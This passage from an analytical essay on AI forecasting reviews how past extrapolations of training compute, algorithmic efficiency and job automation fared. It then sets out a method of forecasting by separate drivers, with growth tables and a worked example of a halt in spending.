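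By 2022 a Google network called CoCa had cut the error to 9.0%. According to the fitted curve, reaching that error should have taken about 30 times the compute of the 2020 leader. Judging by the chips' top speeds and the published training times, CoCa used about four times the 2020 leader's compute. Better methods and a much larger set of training images probably made up the difference. The 5% target is a poor test, because Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong.

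### Extending the 3.4-month doubling

In *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET extrapolated from OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. They priced the projected compute at Google's cloud rates, which they held constant at first.

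| What one training run would cost as much as | Cost | Date on the trend |
|---|---:|---|
| National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory | \$3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | \$13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, at its share of today's economy | \$450 billion | October 2024 |
| The American economy's output for a year | Over \$20 trillion | June 2026 |

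Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would end within two or three years, if it hadn't already. Training GPT-3 had taken less than a fifth of the compute that the trend projected for its release date.

Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date when a training run would cost as much as the whole economy would move only from June 2026 to May 2027. Chip supply also set a limit, because by the end of 2025 one run would occupy every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Engineering was another obstacle. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so Microsoft and Nvidia had to spread each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG over 280 GPUs, and some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further.

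Lohn and Musser were right that training compute would not keep doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained with about one-eightieth of the compute on their trend line. Epoch AI now estimates that the doubling time since 2020 has been 5.2 months.

However, their starting point was doubtful, because the trend implied a \$450 million training run by the end of 2021, roughly 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run up to then. Fivefold growth is also no slower than the 4.3-fold a year that Sevilla and colleagues found for regular-scale systems from 2010 to 2022.

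The dates looked robust because changes in price or chip supply moved them by a year at most. That holds only if compute grows fast enough to soon outweigh any other error. If costs started at GPT-3.5's estimated \$5 million in November 2022 and grew 3.5-fold a year, a single training run would cost as much as annual US GDP around 2035. Correcting the starting point and growth rate moves the date by about nine years.

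Lohn and Musser also inferred that progress would have to rely less on compute and more on algorithms and applications. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to products such as Codex, and they expected that shift to continue. OpenAI did build more products, but it also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Lohn and Musser had estimated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-4 took about 240,000, so they had a good idea of what the next large model would require, though they doubted that OpenAI was focused on building it.

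The engineering obstacle was easier to overcome than some experts had feared. Megatron-Turing NLG used 4,480 GPUs in 2021, and xAI's cluster for Grok 3 had more than 100,000.

### Spending and chips after 2022

Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson. The available estimates support this. Epoch AI puts the training cost of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about \$500 million. But companies' total spending on compute grew far beyond that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent \$433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends as much every four months as the Higgs search cost, though much of the money may go to serving customers.

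Lohn and Musser's comparisons may have misled them. The fusion laboratory, the Higgs search and Apollo were publicly funded projects with no product to sell. Companies could justify larger budgets if they expected revenue, so forecasting how much they would be willing to spend requires estimating that revenue.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---:|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
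| Training cost | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, 2023 | About 6-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold |

Chip performance per dollar was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a sudden change that the average obscures. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat period would have missed the doubling, and one who used only the later period would have greatly overestimated future gains.

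CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* suggests that demand for the largest models was slowing in the early 2020s. Chip sales then grew sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, which shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date, although those chips were also used to serve users and train smaller models.

The table gives reason for caution about extrapolating training compute today. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year while the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of those chips needed for the runs doubles every year. Training for longer can postpone this problem, but not indefinitely.

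### Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI gave each driver its own growth rate but went wrong mainly on algorithmic efficiency. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's later version came close on spending and the price of compute. They left out the lengthening of training runs and expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is threefold. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the underestimate of algorithmic efficiency growth accounts for about three quarters of that gap.

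Cotra based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered it, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a fixed image test but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this driver than on any other. She should have raised the rate, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target.

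The size of her error is still uncertain. The updated interval for the threefold rate, 1.5-fold to 64-fold, is entirely above her estimate, but its low end is not far from it.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reruns Davidson's model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which brings the predicted date for full automation of the economy forward from 2040 to late 2034. Changing the assumptions about what AI could already automate in 2024 brings it forward to around 2030. These dates are still in the future, so only the model's inputs can be checked so far.

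### GPT-5 and the compute nobody counts

Each new numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online publication Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

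The likely reason is that developers changed how they divide compute between pre-training and later training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much for pre-training. In 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of later training by teaching models to reason at length. In Epoch AI's example, a model that costs \$200 million to pre-train and \$2 million to train further could be matched, using the new techniques, with \$20 million of pre-training and the same \$2 million of later training.

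OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments and faced strong competition from Anthropic. A forecaster who knew GPT-5's exact training compute but relied on the old relationship between compute and capability would have predicted a model worse than GPT-4.5.

The relationship had been weakening for some time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, but most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so the largest models were often not the best.

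Total development compute probably still rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training grew from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. GPT-5 therefore shows that capability can rise without more compute in the final training run, but it is much weaker evidence about the total compute needed to develop a better model.

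### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He extrapolated the accuracy of image networks and assumed that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists as a result.

Demand for radiologists grew instead. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and used AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

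Hinton was right that the technology would reach hospitals. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* lists reviewing diagnostic images among the widespread uses of computer vision. But developers often have to adapt a general model to each use. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis. A forecast of job losses needs separate estimates of how accurate the software becomes, how quickly hospitals buy it and how much of a radiologist's job it can replace.

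### Building a forecast by driver

A forecaster can start by giving each driver a growth rate and a limit. The limit matters for drivers such as training time, which Epoch AI found grew 1.53-fold a year. At that rate, a three-month run would become a year-long run in a little over three years, and the developer would risk finishing with a model built on outdated methods.

Projections of compute also need a limit on spending. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* forecasts that compute will keep growing at its recent pace only until around 2030, when data centres for the next models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington research institute, capped its projection at what large technology companies could afford and found that effective compute could still reach about a million times the level used for GPT-4.

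Lead times may limit how fast compute grows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the result. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately, but a data centre costing \$10 billion to \$30 billion takes two to three years. By this reasoning, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. By November 2026, the slowdown had not yet appeared in OpenAI's spending, which Epoch AI now estimates is growing threefold a year, up from 2.2-fold when it made the forecast.

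The forecaster must then state how the drivers depend on one another. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only input that limits the discovery of better methods. In their model, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of efficiency and experimental compute, $\lambda$ measures how much running more experiments helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If laboratories increase training and experimental compute together, halving compute growth also halves capability growth.

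One forecast measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, it predicts that models will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The evidence for the assumption is limited. Within two families of models, each trained with one set of methods, time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between compute and capability but doesn't test whether new ideas are limited by experiments. The model also assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute.

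### A halt in spending, worked through

Adoption needs a lag as well as a growth rate. In the following example, spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.4-fold, so compute grows 4.9-fold. After year 2, spending stops growing. Let $o_t$ be the odds that a firm uses AI in year $t$, meaning the share of firms that do divided by the share that don't, and suppose the odds respond to compute after two years:

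$$\frac{o_t}{o_{t-1}} = \left(\frac{C_{t-2}}{C_{t-3}}\right)^{0.315}$$

The exponent multiplies the odds by 1.65 each year until the halt, about the rate in the Census figures from November 2025 to October 2026. The two-year lag and the 10% starting share are invented.

| Year | Spending | Compute | Compute without the halt | Firms using AI | Firms using AI without the halt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
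| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 12 | 34 | 118 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 12 | 47 | 576 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 12 | 66 | 2,820 | 48% | 58% |
| 6 | 12 | 92 | 13,800 | 50% | 69% |

Compute growth falls to 1.4-fold in year 3, the first year in which spending does not rise. Adoption makes its two largest gains in years 3 and 4 and slows only in year 5, so someone who tracked adoption alone would miss the slowdown in compute for two years.

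The example counts spending when the chips come into use. If investors stopped approving new projects, chips and data centres already ordered would keep arriving, so compute growth would slow later too.

The halt's effect on capability depends heavily on algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year despite the halt, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead of 14.7-fold. If efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, efficiency grows only about 1.26-fold a year and effective compute about 1.8-fold.
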